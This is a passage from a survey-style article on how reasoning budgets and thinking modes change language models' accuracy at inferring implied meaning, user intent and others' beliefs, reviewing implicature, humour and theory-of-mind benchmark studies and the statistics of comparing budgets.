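An on/off comparison may therefore compare thinking in a trace with thinking in a reply. If an assistant with thinking off writes "you mentioned an application form, so I've assumed there's a word limit", it has reasoned about the user's goal in its reply. A tie between "on" and "off" would then show that the model doesn't need a separate trace, which is a weaker conclusion than that it doesn't need to think. Counting all the tokens before the answer, whether in the trace or the reply, would help to distinguish these two explanations. However, the open-ended questions in this test were maths problems, and everyday requests may give a model much less to work out in writing.

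### Other things that change the answer

Scores depend on the form of the question as well as the budget. Lei and colleagues rewrote a set of multiple-choice questions with numerical answers and ran Qwen3-32B on all the versions with thinking off. The model got 77.8% right when it could see the options and 52.6% when it had to produce the number itself. A test of intent that lists four possible readings also makes the task easier, because it supplies hypotheses that the model would have to come up with itself for a real user. Such tests may understate how much thinking real messages need.

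The words that end the thinking can matter even more. When Lei and colleagues began four models' replies with "The answer is" and an open answer box, average accuracy fell from 83.8% to 32.8% on open-ended questions and by 9 points on yes-or-no questions. The phrase made the models commit to an answer before they had worked anything out, so a low-budget condition that uses such a phrase partly measures the phrase's effect.

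Prompt wording can also improve accuracy. Carlon and colleagues found that instructing Qwen3-14B to be concise and reach a usable answer early raised its accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5% on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test. Part of the gain came from finishing sooner, but accuracy was also 2.7 points higher where the reasoning was unfinished both with and without the instruction, so the instruction seems to have changed the reasoning and not just its length. At 2,048 tokens, the gain was too small to be sure of.

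Researchers sometimes lengthen a trace by appending "Wait" whenever the model is about to stop. Zhao and colleagues did this with several open models, and accuracy went up and down with no clear trend. A model trained for high effort would probably have written a different trace.

More thinking can also change how willing a model is to answer. Zhao and colleagues told most of their models to answer only when sure. As gpt-oss-20b's traces on SimpleQA grew, the share of questions it got wrong rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at lower effort. Grok-3 mini, by contrast, made fewer errors at higher effort, mostly because it declined more often. Accuracy alone hides both changes because it counts wrong answers and abstentions equally as failures. A user is much worse off when an assistant acts on a wrong guess than when it asks,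 so a budget test of intent should count correct inferences, incorrect inferences and abstentions separately.

Higher effort may help agents only by leading them to look more things up. With a search tool, GPT-5 mini's accuracy on a set of hard research questions rose from 41.2% to 53.0% as it used more computation. Without the tool, its accuracy did not change even with nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, and wrong answers increased by more than 10 points.

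### How many requests a test needs

When two settings answer the same requests, only the requests where one is right and the other wrong can separate them. Let *d* be the share of such requests and δ the difference in accuracy the test should be able to detect. Each request contributes +1, 0 or −1 to the difference, with a variance close to *d* when δ is small, so the standard error over *n* requests is about √(*d*/*n*). For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at 95% confidence, δ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. Solving for *n* gives

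*n* ≈ 7.84 *d* / δ²

If the settings disagree on 20% of requests and their scores differ by 2 percentage points, detecting the difference takes about 3,900 requests. A difference of 5 points takes about 630, and one of 10 points about 160. With the same rate of disagreement, a test the size of GPQA Diamond (198 questions) can reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more. This seriously limits agent tests, where the differences between budgets have been small.

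Running each request many times doesn't solve this problem, because it makes the result for each request more stable but adds no new requests. Kraishan's study used 12,350 model calls, but they covered only 30 scenarios, five for each bias. Telling the models to restate the numbers in the prompt reduced anchoring in all five anchoring scenarios, but the effect still fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

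A test that is too small will nearly always show "no significant difference", which can be mistaken for evidence that little thinking is enough. To show that two settings are about equally good, a researcher has to choose a margin and show that the difference lies inside it. Lorup did this for Concise-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained to write shorter traces. Over 8,983 problems, Concise-9B used two-thirds as many tokens as the original model. Its accuracy was 0.20 points lower, with a 95% interval from 0.77 lower to 0.36 higher, which was enough to establish equivalence within one point.

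Even then, a model can do worse on a small part of the data. When Lorup let the capped traces continue to 80,000 tokens, Concise-9B solved 15 fewer of the 279 competition maths problems than the original model. An average over thousands of mostly easy requests could hide a similar loss on the few that are hard to interpret.

### Consistent errors and errors that vary

Average accuracy also doesn't show whether a model makes the same mistake every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated the two kinds of error by running each question at least 30 times:

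error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers from single runs scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

The two models described earlier each read 90% of requests correctly, with two possible readings per request. A always misreads the same tenth, while B's misreadings vary from run to run. Hägele and colleagues used three error measures, including the Brier score, which is based on squared error. Both models have an average Brier score of 0.2. All of A's error is bias. For B, bias² is 0.02 and variance is 0.18, so its incoherence is 90%.

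Hägele and colleagues compared the effects of reasoning budgets and natural variation in reasoning length on GPQA. Larger budgets raised accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. They also kept the budget fixed and split the runs on each question into those longer and those shorter than the median. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but the longer runs were much more incoherent, a difference far larger than the budget's effect. Comparing long and short runs could therefore suggest, wrongly for most of these models, that a larger budget increases incoherence.

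Comparing longer and shorter runs on the same question controls for difficulty, but the result is open to dispute. A LessWrong post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, points out that on many questions a short plausible argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support more. Answers from longer runs would then vary more because of the question, regardless of the model. This objection seems right, and it is another reason to trust comparisons of assigned budgets over comparisons of observed lengths.

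Another post, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects to the incoherence measure itself. Incoherence is a share of the total error, so it can be close to 100% even when the total error is tiny. A model that rarely misreads users would still score as highly incoherent if its few mistakes were unpredictable. Someone choosing a reasoning budget should therefore look at the total error first.

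Separating bias from variance is still useful for choosing a remedy, because combining several runs reduces only the errors that vary from run to run. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers of several o4-mini runs, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of runs, while bias stayed the same.

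## Implied meaning in single utterances

The smallest test of whether a model understands intent is a single sentence that implies more than it states. Such sentences are well suited to comparing reasoning budgets because researchers can test the same model on hundreds of them and record which meaning it infers from each. The effect of extra reasoning depends on the kind of implied meaning.

### Kinds of implicature

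The philosopher Paul Grice divided implicatures into two kinds. A generalized implicature arises whenever someone uses a certain word, unless the context blocks it. "Some students passed" suggests that not all of them did, and "you can have soup or salad" suggests that you can't have both. A particularized implicature depends on the specific context. If a detective asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the suspect replies "I wore gloves", the reply means no, but the same words wouldn't mean that in a chat about the weather. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (2026) gives a subtler example. You ask Betsy how Alex's performance at a talent show was, and she replies "Alex sang a song", which suggests that the performance was dull.

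"Some" and "or" are also examples of scalar implicature, which relies on pairs of weaker and stronger words, such as "some" and "all", "or" and "and", or "good" and "excellent". The stronger word entails the weaker one, so a speaker who chooses the weaker one presumably couldn't use the stronger. The rational speech act model described earlier quantifies this inference. Suppose that either all the students passed or only some did, with equal priors and λ = 1. A speaker who knows that only some passed has to say "some". A speaker who knows that all passed could use either word, but "all" is twice as informative, so that speaker says "some" only a third of the time. A listener who hears "some" should therefore assign a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75%, to "not all". This calculation assumes that the speaker knows all the results. If she has seen only half of them, the listener can infer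 little about the rest from "some".

A speaker can also take an implicature back, which linguists call cancellation. For example, "Some of the students passed. In fact, they all did" contains no contradiction.

### What extra thinking should do

Researchers disagree about whether drawing a scalar implicature takes effort for human listeners. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) use that disagreement in *Entertain, then Cancel* to predict how thinking will affect a model.

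On the effort account, which goes back to Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, a listener has to work to get from "some" to "not all". Much of the evidence comes from sentences like "Some elephants are mammals", which is true but odd. Adults who reject it answer more slowly than adults who accept it, and rejections are less common when experimenters hurry people or give them something to memorise. If thinking tokens do for a model what time does for a person, more thinking should produce more implicatures of every kind.

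On Stephen Levinson's default-and-cancel account, a listener automatically takes "some" to imply "not all", and drops that inference when the context or a check of the literal meaning counts against it. A model that uses its reasoning to check what strictly follows should then become more literal about "some" and "or". Its handling of particularized implicatures should stay the same or improve, because "gloves" does not mean "no" by default and the model has to infer it.

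Kou and colleagues suggest a third possibility, based on child development. Children accept the elephant sentence far more often than adults do, so drawing the implicature may depend on competence. Thinking may amplify whichever preference a model already has, which would make small models more literal and large ones less literal.

The human evidence doesn't show which of these accounts is right. Some experiments found that people draw scalar implicatures immediately when the alternatives are prominent. Children who accept the elephant sentence also give it the middle mark on a three-point scale, so they notice something wrong with it but accept it anyway.

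Even when people need time to understand an utterance, they don't necessarily need much. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) describes people acting under time pressure on spoken alerts that didn't fully specify what they referred to. The shorter wording saved 1,148 milliseconds of speech, and people reached an intended target 520 milliseconds sooner. They presumably spent some of the 628-millisecond difference working out what the alert had left unsaid. The study tested how people identify what an alert refers to, not how they interpret words like "some", but the result fits the earlier observation that people handle most everyday requests without deliberating.

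### One model, more or less thinking

A typical item in Kou and colleagues' experiment gives a speaker's sentence, "Some teenagers criticize Guy", and a second statement, "Not all teenagers criticize Guy". The model must answer yes or no to whether it would conclude that the speaker believes the second statement. "Yes" is the pragmatic reading, which includes the implicature, and "no" is the literal one. The measure is

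Δ*R* = *R*(with thinking) − *R*(without thinking)

where *R* is the percentage of answers that take the pragmatic reading, averaged over the items. For "some" and "or" neither answer counts as correct, so Δ*R* records a change of interpretation and not a gain or loss of accuracy. For indirect answers and figurative language, where one reading is right, *R* is simply accuracy.

The design avoids most of the problems in budget comparisons. Kou and colleagues ran 40 open models and seven closed ones. Each model answered the same items with the same weights and sampling settings, three times per item, and ended its own trace unless it reached a safety limit of 8,192 tokens. If a model had a thinking switch, they used it. To turn thinking off in most open models without a switch, they closed the trace before it began, a format those models had not learned to handle. For gpt-oss and GPT-5, they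 compared the lowest effort level with the highest.

Thinking led 30 of the 40 open models to read "some", "or" or both more literally. Of the other ten, four became less literal, five showed no significant change and one shifted only in the yes-or-no format. In Qwen3-8B, pragmatic readings of "some" fell by 28.2 points (95% interval 16.7 to 41.0) and those of "or" by 36.4 points. In Qwen3-32B, they fell by 51.3 and 46.5 points. GPT-5 read "some" pragmatically 20.6 points less often at high effort than at minimal effort, and "or" 18.8 points less often.

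These first tests used only 26 to 33 items per word for the open models, so Kou and colleagues repeated many of them with 300. On the larger set, Qwen3-8B's rate of pragmatic readings of "some" dropped from 38.8% to 1.1%. Of the 48 shifts they measured on the larger sets, 47 remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Machine-translated German and Chinese versions showed the same drop.

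The results are strong evidence against the effort account, at least for models. They don't support the developmental account either, since Qwen3-32B turned more literal than Qwen3-8B. The default-and-cancel account fits better, but not completely. Qwen3-14B barely changed on the test Kou and colleagues had committed to in advance, which pooled several types of word. Results for modal verbs were inconsistent, and OLMo-3-32B-Think interpreted them 29.7 points *more* pragmatically with thinking.

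### The first hundred tokens and the rest

Setting caps between no thinking and natural stopping shows that the change doesn't run in one direction. For Qwen3-8B, the percentage of pragmatic readings was:

| Thinking allowed | "some" | "or" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5 | 37.4 |
| 128 tokens | 66.7 | 41.4 |
| 512 tokens | 34.6 | 22.2 |
| 1,024 tokens | 7.7 | 6.1 |
| Natural stopping | 1.3 | 1.0 |

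A little thinking more than doubled the rate of pragmatic readings of "some", but with a lot of thinking they nearly disappeared. An experiment that compared only thinking "off" with thinking "on" would have missed the rise. The capped runs ended with a phrase about the user's limited time, which might have favoured the quick, everyday reading. Kou and colleagues also tried closing the reasoning trace without the phrase at 1,024 tokens, and the result hardly changed.

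To find where the reading changes, Kou and colleagues cut complete traces at several points, from 32 to 2,048 tokens. At each cut they closed the trace, without adding a phrase about time, and made the model answer from what it had written. In Qwen3-8B the pragmatic reading of "some" rose from 35.8% with an empty trace to 52.0% after 128 tokens, then fell to 1.1% by the end, a pattern they call "entertain, then cancel". The initial rise of 16 points is smaller than the 37 points in the table, though the items also differ.

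The fall is much more common across models than the early rise. Qwen3-32B's share of pragmatic readings fell by 17.2 points in the first 128 tokens and by 56.7 points in total. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning also had no early rise, and its share fell from 61.5% to 9.0%. In Qwen3.8-27B, the newest open model tested, pragmatic readings of "or" fell from 38.4% to zero, but those of "some" fell only from 28.2% to 16.7%.

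Kou and colleagues also report that 67.4% of Qwen3-8B's traces on "some" gave a pragmatic answer at one or more cuts and a literal one at the end. That probably overstates how common the pattern is, because one pragmatic answer at any of up to eight cuts was enough. If each of eight independent cuts had just a 10% chance of a stray pragmatic answer, 57% of traces would qualify. The averaged curves don't have this problem, but in both measures an answer forced at token 128 shows what the model does when stopped there, which may not match any interpretation it held while writing.

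The wording of the traces does little to help locate the switch to a literal answer. Kou and colleagues expected phrases such as "technically" and "strictly speaking" to come just before the switch. Such phrases preceded it in 20.6% of the Qwen3-8B traces that switched, but they appeared in 39.1% of the traces that didn't.

Step-by-step reasoning in the visible reply reduced pragmatic readings of "some" less than a full thinking trace did. With thinking off and an instruction to reason first, Qwen3-8B gave the pragmatic reading 10.3% of the time, compared with 29.5% when it answered immediately and almost 0% after a full trace. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 46.2% with visible reasoning, 65.4% with an immediate answer, and 15.4% after a full trace.

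For this kind of inference, then, Qwen3-8B doesn't need a large budget and gets further from the everyday reading with one. But switching thinking off isn't dependable either, since the model then missed "not all" seven times in ten. Even at the best cap it missed it a third of the time. (A later section covers the remedy of taking the answer from an early point in the trace.)

### Models that go the other way

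DeepSeek-V4, which is not included in the count of 40, became more pragmatic with thinking. Its pragmatic readings of "some" rose by 8.9 points in the Pro version and 16.9 points in the smaller Flash version, and Pro's pragmatic readings of lexical scales (pairs such as "good" and "excellent") rose by 41.7 points. With thinking, GPT-5.4's literal readings of "or" rose by 20 points, but it did not become more literal about "some". The results from these newer models suggest that long thinking doesn't have to produce literal readings.

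Claude Sonnet 4.6 also seemed to become more pragmatic, until Kou and colleagues changed the question. In one variant they asked whether the speaker had left the matter open, so that the pragmatic answer became "no" instead of "yes". In another they asked the model to choose whether, given the first sentence, the second must be true, may be true or false, or must be false. They also removed the speaker's sentence to see whether thinking simply made the model say "yes" more often. The table gives the change in points from least to most thinking, across all the logical words.

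| Model | Pragmatic, original question | Pragmatic, reversed question | Pragmatic, three choices | "Yes" with no speaker's sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −15.2 | −3.4 | −8.8 | +26.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +19.2 | −13.0 | −9.7 | +7.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +10.8 | +5.0 | −1.3 | +3.9 |

A bias towards answering "yes" would make a model look more pragmatic on the original question and less pragmatic on the reversed one. Sonnet showed this pattern, so the bias probably explains most of its apparent gain. Opus became more pragmatic under both wordings, which suggests a small real shift. GPT-5 became more literal even though thinking made it more likely to answer "yes", so the bias can't explain its result.

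The same check makes the headline figure for Qwen3-8B less reliable. On the reversed question, thinking raised its pragmatic readings by 22.7 points from nearly zero, so part of the fall on the original question comes from a growing preference for "no". Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b became more literal under both wordings, so their results are more reliable.

Kou and colleagues rely on the three-choice format to rule out such preferences. Of the 24 models they tested in this format on the larger sets, 21 became more literal about at least one of the two words. But the format asks what *must* be true if the first sentence is true, which is a question about logic, and the correct answer is "may be true or false". A model that moves towards that answer after thinking may only have read the question more carefully. Kou and colleagues acknowledge that the format shifts the question away from what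 the speaker believes. The reversed question stays closer to the speaker's statement, but they tried it on only a few models.

### When a literal reading is a mistake

"Some" is logically compatible with "all", so a model can decline to conclude "not all" without breaking any rule of English. The yes-or-no question also does not measure the model's confidence. In the calculation with the students, the right confidence in "not all" was 75%, and readers might disagree about whether that is enough to conclude that the speaker believes it. Thinking may therefore have raised the standard of proof that models apply without much changing their estimate of the speaker's meaning.

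Kou and colleagues mention "some of the tests failed", said to an assistant, as a case where the interpretation could matter. Suppose a programmer types this to a coding assistant and asks for a fix. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that 30% of broken builds fail every test, and that programmers say "some of the tests failed" 5% of the time when every test failed and 60% of the time when only some did. The products are 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the probability that every test failed drops from 30% to 0.015 / 0.435, or about 3%. A strictly literal reader would rule out only the case in which no test failed, so its estimate would stay at 30%.

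When every test fails, the cause is usually something they all share, such as a missing package or a broken configuration file, while partial failure points to the code that changed. The pragmatic assistant would therefore start with the changed code. The literal one would check the set-up first, or ask whether every test failed, which the programmer thinks they have already answered. This wastes a minute or two, but almost no time if the assistant can run the tests itself and see which ones fail.

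Taking an instruction literally can cause harm. "Delete some of the old builds to free up space" is literally satisfied by deleting all of them. But someone who writes "if some of the tests fail, don't deploy" does want the literal reading, because the assistant shouldn't deploy if all the tests fail either. Neither reading is always right, so users need a model that chooses between them based on context. Kou and colleagues measured which conclusions models accept about short, isolated sentences, but not what an agent does with its instructions. A model could do poorly on their measure and still leave a few old builds alone.

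The experiments varied one feature of the situation, how much the speaker knew. In some scenarios the speaker had checked every object before saying "some", and in others only part of them. A panel of annotators judged 24 of the scenarios without seeing the intended answers. They found "some" misleading in every case where the speaker had checked everything and all the objects fitted the description, and fine in every case where the speaker had not checked everything. Most models made little use of this difference. With thinking, Qwen3-32B drew the implicature only 4.2 points more often when the speaker was fully informed. For gpt-oss-120b, the gap was 84.0 points at low effort but shrank to 62.5 points at high effort. The extra thinking made this one model worse at using evidence it had, and the fact that "some" is logically compatible with "all" does not justify the decline.

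### Training can shift the starting point

If thinking makes a model interpret language more literally, training on long reasoning may also make the answers it gives without thinking more literal. Kou and colleagues tested this on models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. They had each copy answer without thinking, using the same prompt with four worked examples, and scored the answers.

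OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gave "some" a pragmatic reading in 75.6% of items when it had been trained only to continue text. That rate fell to 39.7% after fine-tuning on written reasoning traces, then rose to 53.8% after preference tuning, which trains a model towards the better of two responses. It fell again to 32.1% during reinforcement learning. As immediate answers became more literal, thinking had fewer pragmatic readings left to change, and its effect on "some" shrank from −32.1 points after preference tuning to −2.6 after reinforcement learning.

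Kou and colleagues had predicted that reinforcement learning on checkable problems would cause the fall in pragmatic readings, since it rewards strict deduction, but the evidence is mixed. When the developers applied reinforcement learning on maths directly to the original OLMo-3, without the reasoning traces, the rate of pragmatic readings stayed at 78.2%. In Tülu-3, another open model, the rate fell from 46.2% to 14.1% with preference tuning and stayed there after later reinforcement learning. One model that learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning read "some" pragmatically in 85.9% of items, up from 41.0% for the model it started from. How a model is trained evidently matters more than whether it has had reasoning training at all.

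This complicates advice to turn thinking down. A low budget can keep a model from drifting toward a literal reading while it thinks, but it can't undo a tendency toward literal readings that training has already built into the model's immediate answers.

### Inferences that need the context

Thinking has had better results where the meaning depends on the setting. In Qwen3-8B it raised accuracy by 10.7 points on figurative language and by 17.5 on one set of indirect answers. In one example from that set, a friend asks "Do you want a new challenge?" and the other person replies that work has been boring, which means yes. Kou and colleagues also tested presuppositions, which are assumptions built into a sentence, and found a gain of 22.2 points. For example, "my sister's car" presupposes that the speaker has a sister. They ran 14 models on the same indirect answers and on a collection of naturally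 occurring presuppositions, and thinking made none of them significantly worse on either.

The gain was less clear on LUDWIG, another collection of indirect answers, where Qwen3-8B improved by 6.5 points with an interval that included zero. Kou and colleagues also ran LUDWIG with the prompts from its original paper, this time including a 512-token cap on thinking. Without worked examples, accuracy was 79.7% with thinking off, 84.0% with the cap and 82.0% with natural stopping. With five examples, it was 71.9%, 79.6% and 78.6%. Accuracy was higher with thinking in both settings, but natural stopping did not improve on the 512-token cap.

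A harder test includes real conversation. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) introduces ImplicatureX, a set of 271 implicatures, each with a follow-up that cancels it. The set has 46 scalar items with "some", 31 items from newspaper articles, 144 two-line exchanges written for research, and 50 items from recorded telephone conversations. In one of the telephone items, a speaker says "We're close to the golf course", which implies that the family plays there, then cancels the implication by adding later that the house is taking up their time.

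Each model judged whether a stated interpretation was true or false. The table shows how often it accepted the implicature, with thinking off and then on. Qwen3 had 512 tokens for thinking, and the GPT models ran at medium effort.

| | "Some" | Newspaper | Written exchanges | Telephone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 89% → 59% | 90% → 84% | 67% → 53% | 42% → 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96% → 93% | 87% → 90% | 71% → 77% | 48% → 42% |
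| GPT-5.2 | 80% → 67% | 81% → 87% | 67% → 74% | 50% → 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 89% → 83% | 90% → 84% | 76% → 81% | 44% → 44% |
| People | 100% | 90% | 91% | 78% |

The pattern for "some" matches Kou and colleagues' result, and the three larger or newer models gained a little from thinking on the written exchanges. On the telephone conversations, thinking didn't help any of the four models, and all of them remained about 30 points or more below people. When Kou and colleagues reran the telephone part with Qwen3-8B, it scored 36.0% without thinking, 40.0% with 512 tokens and 38.7% with natural stopping.

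The scores warrant some caution. The expected answer is always "true", so a model's bias towards or against that answer can raise or lower its score regardless of how well it infers meaning. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest in the family, scored exactly 0% on all four groups with thinking off. Two large models got every "some" item right even when Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues removed the speaker's words, so a perfect score on those items may not depend on what the speaker said. There are 50 telephone items, so each answer changes that score by two percentage points. The human figures come from ratings on a seven-point scale, so the comparison with people is approximate.

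Thinking did help some models recognise when a speaker had taken back an implied meaning, which matters for assistants because users often correct themselves. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues counted a cancellation as recognised if the model's probability for the implicature fell after the follow-up. On the telephone items, recognition rose with thinking from 64% to 88% for Qwen3-14B and from 32% to 46% for GPT-5.2, but fell from 38% to 36% for GPT-5.4. People recognised 92%. For "some", which implies "not all", Qwen3-8B in Kou and colleagues' rerun recognised 46.4% of cancellations without thinking, 85.5% with 512 tokens and 94.2% with natural stopping. The same thinking cut its recognition of the original implicature from 100% to 65.2%.

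All of these tests show the model the candidate meaning. Jokes can test a model without that help, because understanding a joke requires finding an unstated connection. *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (Narad, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes HumorBench, in which a model reads a description of a cartoon and its caption, then explains the joke in its own words. One cartoon shows a politician addressing woodland animals, with the caption "As a weasel, I need your vote." A good explanation has to mention that people call politicians weasels. The benchmark has 499 such points across about 300 cartoons, and another model checks whether the explanations include them. That model agreed with human graders 92% of the time and tended to be lenient.

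Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered 80.4% of the points without thinking and 83.6% with a cap of 1,024 tokens, the smallest it accepted. Its score fell with larger caps, while OpenAI's o-series models and Alibaba's Qwen Plus generally improved at higher settings. Claude's gain of 3.2 percentage points may be partly luck. According to the sample-size formula given earlier, a test with 499 points can reliably detect a difference of about 5.6 percentage points if two settings disagree on a fifth of the points. Too much thinking does not easily explain Claude's later fall, because most of its responses ran to hundreds of tokens, far below their caps. Qwen Plus also rarely used more than 400 tokens, even when it could use 2,000. Narad and colleagues call the fall puzzling and do not explain it.

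They also found that practice on maths and science helped models explain jokes. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason only from such problems, yet it explained clearly more of the humour than the model it was trained from and came close to the full R1. This seems to conflict with the conclusion, reported earlier, that such practice doesn't transfer to social reasoning. Understanding a joke may be more like solving a puzzle, where you can tell when an answer fits, than like judging what a particular person has in mind.

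## Inferring what other people believe and want

Judging what a particular person has in mind often means working out what they know, what they have missed and what they think others know. Psychologists and AI researchers usually test this with short stories. Here is one:

Ana puts the office key in a drawer and goes to lunch. While she is out, Ben moves it to a shelf.

- Where is the key? It is on the shelf. This question has order 0, because it involves nobody's mind.
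- Where does Ana think the key is? She thinks it is in the drawer. This question has order 1, and Ana has a false belief.

Now suppose Ana saw Ben through a window and he didn't notice her, so she correctly believes the key is on the shelf. The question "Where does Ben think Ana thinks the key is?" has order 2, because it involves Ben's belief about Ana's belief. The answer is the drawer. Each extra order adds another person's belief, so a question of order 4 might be "Where does Dina think Carl thinks Ben thinks Ana thinks the key is?"

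### Characters in a story and the person asking

A theory-of-mind test gives the model nearly everything it needs, because the story describes who saw what and the question names the person whose belief matters. A user's message provides neither kind of information. *Mind Your Theory*, by Wagner, Alon and colleagues, divides theory of mind into two steps. The first is deciding whether to reason about someone's mind and how deeply, and the second is making the inference. The paper argues that most benchmarks skip the first step.

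The two tasks do overlap. Suppose a user last opens a shared folder on Monday, a colleague replaces the draft in it on Tuesday, and the user then writes "send Priya the draft in the folder". An assistant that can see the folder's history can work out that the user has a false belief about what the folder contains, just as Ana does about the drawer. But the history doesn't show whether the user wants Priya to have the text they read on Monday or the latest version, so the assistant still has to make a judgement about that.

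One experiment suggests that a model can be better at planning around a person's preferences than at finding them out. In *Do large language models have a planning theory of mind?* (2025), people scored 11% higher than OpenAI's o1-preview on a task that required finding out what someone else preferred. When the task supplied the preferences and left only the planning, o1-preview did better than people. The suggested explanation is that people know to ask about preferences. A high score on story questions is therefore limited evidence that a model will understand its user.

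### Nine models on three benchmarks

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of models with and without reasoning. It tests five reasoning models and four non-reasoning ones on three multiple-choice benchmarks. HiToM has stories like Ana's, with questions from order 0 to 4 and characters who may deceive each other. ToMATO has conversations between role-playing characters, with questions up to order 2 about what they think, feel or intend. ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states at order 1. The table shows percent accuracy without reasoning, then with it.

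| Pair | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

The reasoning model in each pair scored higher in every comparison on ToMBench, lower in every comparison on ToMATO, and lower in three of five on HiToM. Only the two Qwen pairs compare the same weights with thinking on and off. On HiToM, thinking raised the score in one of these pairs and lowered it in the other.

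The results are more informative when split by order. R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 on first-order questions, 76.2% to 65.0%, but did much worse on fourth-order questions, 19.6% to 60.8%. Qwen3-32B did better with thinking at every order, which fits the theoretical argument that a written trace helps when each step depends on the one before. To answer a nested question, a model has to follow the object from move to move and keep track of who was in the room for each one.

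Gong and colleagues also varied the effort level of OpenAI's models. o3's accuracy on HiToM fell from 83.8% at the lowest effort to 69.3% at the highest, but effort made a negligible difference on ToMATO and ToMBench. They conclude that long thinking hurts performance when a theory-of-mind question is complex.

### Whether long thinking caused the errors

A simpler possible explanation is that an output limit cut replies off before the model answered, and the scoring counted them as errors. Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens for every model whose limit they could adjust. R1's wrong answers on HiToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, which is about 2,000 tokens at the four to five characters per token typical of English.

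The other HiToM results fit this explanation as well as they fit the idea that longer reasoning causes mistakes. Higher-order questions led to longer responses, so more responses would have reached the limit. Raising o3's effort would also have made more responses reach it, because OpenAI's output limit includes the hidden reasoning. ToMATO and ToMBench are easier, which would explain why effort made little difference on them.

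One experiment nearly settles the matter. When the researchers stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its HiToM accuracy rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. The cap affects only replies whose thinking runs past 1,500 tokens, and the shorter replies should have stayed the same because the model chose its tokens without randomness. So on at least 22% of the questions, Qwen3-8B could answer correctly at 1,500 tokens but failed to do so when left to continue. If the original runs stopped at 2,048 tokens, most of these replies probably never reached an answer. If they had no limit, the model must have reasoned from right answers to wrong ones, which would strongly support Gong and colleagues' conclusion.

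The paper doesn't establish which of these happened. Its description of the set-up gives the 2,048-token limit, but a caption describes the same baseline as having no limit. Neither the main text nor the appendices explain how the researchers scored cut-off answers. The fall in o3's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that high effort harms theory of mind. Rerunning the test with a token limit high enough for every reply to finish would show which explanation is right.

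Truncation probably doesn't explain the whole loss. On ToMATO, R1's errors were much less concentrated among the longest responses, yet it still scored 3.3 points below V3. Gong and colleagues also found reasoning mistakes in the traces behind wrong answers. In some, the model updated a character's belief after the character had left the room. In others, it treated a character's claim about an object's location as fact. The researchers did not count each kind of mistake, so it isn't clear how much of the loss these mistakes explain.

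A little written reasoning did help on HiToM. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step in their replies raised DeepSeek-V3's score from 66.5% to 72.3% and Qwen3-32B's, with thinking off, from 52.5% to 64.7%. But both starting scores are lower than the same models' scores in the main comparison, and the gains over those higher scores are only 2.9 and 6.1 points.

### Answer options

In the HiToM example that Gong and colleagues give, the model has to choose among 15 possible locations. When they removed the options and asked for the location directly, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 69.1% for R1 and from 48.1% to 62.9% for Qwen3-8B with thinking on. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 55.7% to 51.0%.

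With thinking, Qwen3-8B did worse when it had options to choose from but nearly 12 points better when it had none. The version without options is closer to real use.

Gong and colleagues think the options distract reasoning models, which look for ways to justify particular choices instead of following the story. The traces they include support this. But a model without 15 options to consider may also finish sooner, so fewer replies would reach the limit. Comparing trace lengths with and without options would help separate the two effects.

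The researchers also tried hiding the options until the model had finished thinking. This improved accuracy on HiToM but not on ToMATO or ToMBench. Questions on the latter two are more open-ended, so a model can settle on a reasonable interpretation that isn't among the choices. In one ToMBench story, a manager wants to get an employee the best possible evaluation. He looks through the employee's review form, then nods as the employee walks past. According to the answer key, he is nodding to tell the employee that he is getting a high evaluation. Many readers would instead choose the option that says the manager is greeting him. When the answer key depends on a debatable judgement like this, a model that gives a different answer hasn't clearly failed at theory of mind.

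### More effort, different errors

Earlier results show a problem with high effort that truncation is unlikely to explain. *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, by Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues, tested two OpenAI models at three effort levels on ParaphrasedToMi, a reworded set of stories about moved objects. The benchmark scores questions about false and true beliefs separately.

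| Effort | o3-mini, false belief | o3-mini, true belief | o1, false belief | o1, true belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62.5% | 65.5% | 98.5% | 37.0% |
| Medium | 90.5% | 38.5% | 96.0% | 45.5% |
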